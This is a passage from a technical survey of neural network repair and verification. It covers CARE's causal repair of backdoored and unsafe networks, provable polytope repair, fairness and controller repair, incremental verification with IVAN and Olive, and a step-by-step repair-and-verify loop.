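Editing the weights directly avoids retraining. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, introduced CARE, which first looks for the hidden units (neurons) that cause the unwanted behaviour. To test a unit, CARE holds its output at a fixed value β, runs the network on many sampled inputs, and averages a measure y of the misbehaviour:

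attribution = E[y | do(unit = β)]

The notation "do" means that CARE sets the value directly instead of selecting inputs that produce it. For a backdoor, y is the score of the attacker's class. CARE then selects the top 10 per cent of units and adjusts only their weights.

The adjustment uses particle swarm optimisation. Twenty candidate settings of the weights move through the space of possible values, each drawn towards the best setting it has found and the best that any of them has found. The best setting is the one with the lowest value of

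(1 − α) × misbehaviour + α × (1 − accuracy)

where α sets the relative importance of accuracy. The search ends when the property passes CARE's check, when ten iterations in a row bring no improvement, or after 100 iterations. CARE rejects the result if accuracy has fallen by more than three percentage points.

Choosing units by their causal effect makes the repair much more effective. On three networks with backdoors, CARE, which chooses units this way, reduced the attack's success rate by 99.5 per cent on average. The reduction was 6.4 per cent with randomly chosen units, 27 per cent with units chosen by gradients, and 36 per cent when the search could change every weight but had no extra time.

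*DeepProv* (2025) also changes selected units, and reports separate repairs for different attacks on an MNIST classifier. The table compares some of its results with CARE's. The failure rate for backdoors is the share of triggered images that the network assigns to the attacker's class, while for DeepProv it is the share of attacked images that the network misclassifies.

| Method | Test | Failures before (%) | Failures after (%) | Change in ordinary accuracy (points) |
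|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | backdoor, traffic signs | 98.1 | 0 | −0.03 |
| CARE | backdoor, Fashion-MNIST | 99.8 | 0.07 | +0.6 |
| DeepProv | one-step gradient attack | 94.7 | 26.9 | −0.6 |
| DeepProv | repeated gradient attack | 96.5 | 26.2 | −0.7 |
| DeepProv | attack with estimated gradients | 86.9 | 13.0 | −1.8 |
| DeepProv | attack with random squares | 61.6 | 41.7 | −0.6 |

These results come from tests, not proofs. In *DeepProv*, repairing a model against one attack often partly protected it against others, though less against more complex attacks. CARE's backdoor results have a different weakness because Sun and colleagues measured success with a reconstructed trigger, on the assumption that the developer does not know the real one. They acknowledge that the reconstruction does not look exactly like the original, so a developer who later finds the real trigger should test the repaired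 model with that too.

CARE repaired three ACAS Xu networks, each of which violated a safety property. Sun and colleagues sampled 10,000 counterexamples for each network. After the repair, 0.65 per cent of them still violated the property in one network, 0.01 per cent in another and none in the third. For each network, they also sampled 10,000 inputs that it had handled correctly before the repair, and none of these violated the property afterwards.

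The first two networks would still fail verification, because one counterexample is enough to fail and a violation rate of 0.65 per cent in a sample of 10,000 means 65 of them. The third may also fail, because finding no violations in its sample only limits the failure rate to about 0.03 per cent of inputs drawn in the same way. CARE, however, treats a property as satisfied when the measured violation rate is below a chosen threshold.

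Its fairness repairs were less complete. They reduced the difference between groups in the probability of a favourable prediction by 62 per cent on average, but in three of the six cases the difference still exceeded the one-percentage-point limit.

### Solving for a repair with a guarantee

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) treats repair as a problem with an exact solution. Pointwise repair makes the network satisfy a property on a finite list of inputs, while polytope repair makes it satisfy the property at every point in a region with flat sides.

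The small network from the background section, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), shows the difference. Suppose the property is that y never exceeds 1.8. The network violates it at (1, 0), where both hidden units equal 1 and y is 2. If the repair may change the two output weights w₁ and w₂, fixing this point requires only

w₁ + w₂ ≤ 1.8

The weights 1 and 0.8 satisfy this condition. But at (1, 1), h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 0, so y is still 2. The pointwise repair fixed the known counterexample but left another.

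Polytope repair relies on the network being linear within each region where no ReLU changes state. The line x₁ = x₂ divides the input square into two such regions, both triangles. A linear function on a triangle reaches its maximum at a corner, so checking the four corners of the square covers every input. The corner (1, 1) adds the condition 2w₁ ≤ 1.8, and the other two corners add nothing stricter. Setting both weights to 0.9 meets all the conditions while keeping the largest weight change as small as possible, and a linear program can find this solution.

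Changing weights in an earlier layer would also move the line between the regions. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* avoids this with a decoupled network, which keeps two sets of weights. The old weights determine which units are active, and the new ones compute the values. The output is then linear in the changed weights of any one layer, so a linear program can still find the change.

The guarantee covers only the points or regions in the program, and the number of corners limits how large those regions can be. A box around a 784-pixel image has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners even before the ReLUs divide it, so the method cannot list them all for a single robustness property, let alone for a global one. The method works for regions with few dimensions, such as a line of images between a clear photograph and a foggy one.

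When Sun and colleagues ran a provable-repair tool on the three ACAS Xu networks, it removed 97.4 per cent of the violations in their test set and lowered performance by 0.01 per cent. They report that CARE removed 99.6 per cent and lowered performance by 0.15 per cent. The provable-repair tool's guarantee is consistent with a result below 100 per cent because the test set presumably included inputs outside the repaired set.

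More recent work tries to extend guarantees beyond the inputs used for the repair. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents PROF, which uses interval bounds to guide a network towards consistent outputs for people who differ only in a sensitive attribute. They report generalisation of up to 95.93 per cent on full datasets and 93.16 per cent on the entire input space. This is much broader than repairing only selected inputs, but even the best results do not show that the property holds for every input.

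*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) explains why fully general repair is hard. The task is to decide whether changing at most k weights can make the property hold for all inputs. A repair tool therefore has to search for weights that pass a check over every input, whereas a verifier performs that check for one given set of weights. The paper also notes that existing tools search over continuous weights and then round them. Rounding can break a condition that the solution meets exactly, as the two weights of 0.9 do here, so the developer has to verify the rounded weights.

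### Why a local fix needs a complete check

The same weights determine the network's output for every input, so changing them to fix one region also affects others. Suppose the small network must also give an output of at least 0.95 whenever x₂ = 1. The original network satisfies this, with a lowest value of 1 at (0, 1). After the repair changes the weights to 0.9, the output there is 0.9, which violates the new requirement. A linear program that includes both requirements has a solution if it can also add a constant to the output. Weights of 0.85 and a constant of 0.1 keep y at or below 1.8 everywhere and at or above 0.95 where x₂ = 1.

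A repair can reduce global robustness even if it changes no answers outside the repaired region. With ε = 0.05, the one-input classifier whose score difference is 4x − 2 has a smallest safe margin threshold of 0.2. If a repair changes the answer from A to B between 0.69 and 0.71 and leaves every other score unchanged, the threshold rises to 1.04, because the input 0.76 has a margin of 1.04 and a perturbation of 0.05 now moves it into the repaired region. A developer who checked only the repaired interval would miss this because the new violations start from inputs outside it.

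Some control systems allow a partial check. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) covers controllers with a barrier certificate, a function that separates the states the system can reach from unsafe ones. When a new obstacle appears, the method repairs the controller and certificate in a nearby region, then checks the interface where control switches between that region and the rest. For one obstacle this took 68 seconds, compared with 1,516 seconds for retraining the controller and a global certificate. For four others in the same benchmark it took about 14 seconds each, while retraining apparently failed. The time saved depends on a separate repaired region with a checked interface, which an ordinary classifier with shared weights lacks.

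### Reusing the earlier proof

The solver took 208 hours for the 400 cells of the lane-following study, so running it again after each of ten repairs would take about 12 weeks. Incremental verification is meant to shorten this time by reusing work from verifying the previous version of the model.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) introduces IVAN, which works with branch-and-bound verifiers. IVAN saves the tree of splits from the first proof and reuses it for the updated network. Each branch assumes that certain ReLUs are active or inactive, and the leaves are the subproblems that the verifier solved. Together the leaves cover every case, whatever the weights are, so the property holds if the verifier can prove all of them for the updated network. If it can't prove a leaf, it splits that leaf further, so the method remains sound and complete.

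In one example, the original proof analysed nine subproblems, five of which were leaves. IVAN starts from the leaves, so it analyses only those five for the updated network. It also removes splits that did little to improve the bounds the first time, which reduces the tree to three subproblems. If the updated network needs more splits, IVAN gives priority to the units where splitting worked well before.

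For a small change to the last layer, Ugare and colleagues prove that the old tree is certain to work. The size of the change must be no larger than

(smallest lower bound in the proof) / (largest size of the hidden values)

for a property about a single output. In the small network, the original proof that y is at most 2.5 had 0.5 to spare, and the hidden values have a Euclidean size of at most 2. The limit is therefore 0.25. Lowering both output weights from 1 to 0.9 is a change of about 0.14, so that proof still holds after the repair.

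The table shows how the speed-up depends on the update. A value below 1 means that IVAN was slower than starting again.

| Networks | Update | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | rounding weights to 16 bits | 1.9 to 4.4 |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | rounding weights to 8 bits | 1.3 to 2.0 |
| ACAS Xu | rounding weights to 16 bits | 9.5 |
| ACAS Xu | rounding weights to 8 bits | 3.1 |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | random change of 2% to every weight | 1.3 to 2.0 |
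| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | random change of 5% to every weight | 0.6 to 1.6 |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | random change of 10% to every weight | 0.6 to 1.1 |

The largest gains came on difficult problems, where the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7 in the best case. Easy problems became slightly slower, but they took little time anyway. Giving a mixed-integer solver the earlier solution as a starting point hardly sped it up.

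IVAN requires the old and new networks to have the same architecture, and its main tests used networks with rounded weights rather than repaired networks. A network with a small weight edit should benefit similarly. A network retrained from a new seed probably won't, because its units may not have the same functions as the corresponding units in the old network.

A newer tool, Olive, also reuses the earlier splits. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* that it matches IVAN when the property holds and does clearly better when a counterexample exists. This advantage is useful during repair, when early attempts are likely to fail.

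### The complete loop

No study described here carries out the whole process from a global counterexample to a verified repair. The following procedure combines its parts.

1. Before starting, write down the property, the input domain, the radius, any margin or confidence threshold, the lowest acceptable accuracy and the maximum number of rounds. Also list every other property that the system must satisfy.
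2. Verify the exact version that will run, including its number format. If the answer is "unknown", allow more time or try another verifier. If the verifier proves every property, go to step 8.
3. Run the deployed network on the counterexample, ask an expert whether the answer is wrong, and rule out causes other than the data.
4. If the data remain the likely cause, rank the training examples by influence, look for gaps near the counterexample, and use the records of origin to find the source.
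5. Choose a repair from the table at the start of this section. Keep some of the counterexamples out of the repair. If the repair involves retraining, use several seeds.
6. Test the new version on the held-back counterexamples, on fresh attacks and on ordinary inputs. Discard it if accuracy is below the limit or the old violation remains.
7. Count this as one round. If the limit is reached, stop without releasing the network. Otherwise return to step 2 if the new version passed step 6, or to step 5 if it did not.
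8. Check that accuracy and the share of realistic inputs above the threshold are acceptable. If they are, stop and release that version with a record of what the verifier proved. If not, return to step 5 while rounds remain.

The property and threshold must stay fixed throughout. Otherwise a developer can always make the network pass by reducing the radius or raising the margin threshold. Although a proof remains valid however many versions are tried, an estimate from sampling becomes less reliable because one version may pass the same 10,000 inputs by luck. A sampled guarantee for the final version therefore needs a fresh sample.

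If the loop ends without a proof, the developer may still use the network in a more limited way. Grese and Pasareanu suggest using verified regions as run-time guards, so that the system relies on the network only for inputs inside those regions and passes the rest to a safety controller or a person. Such a system needs its own specification and verification, because the guard and the fallback determine some of its answers.
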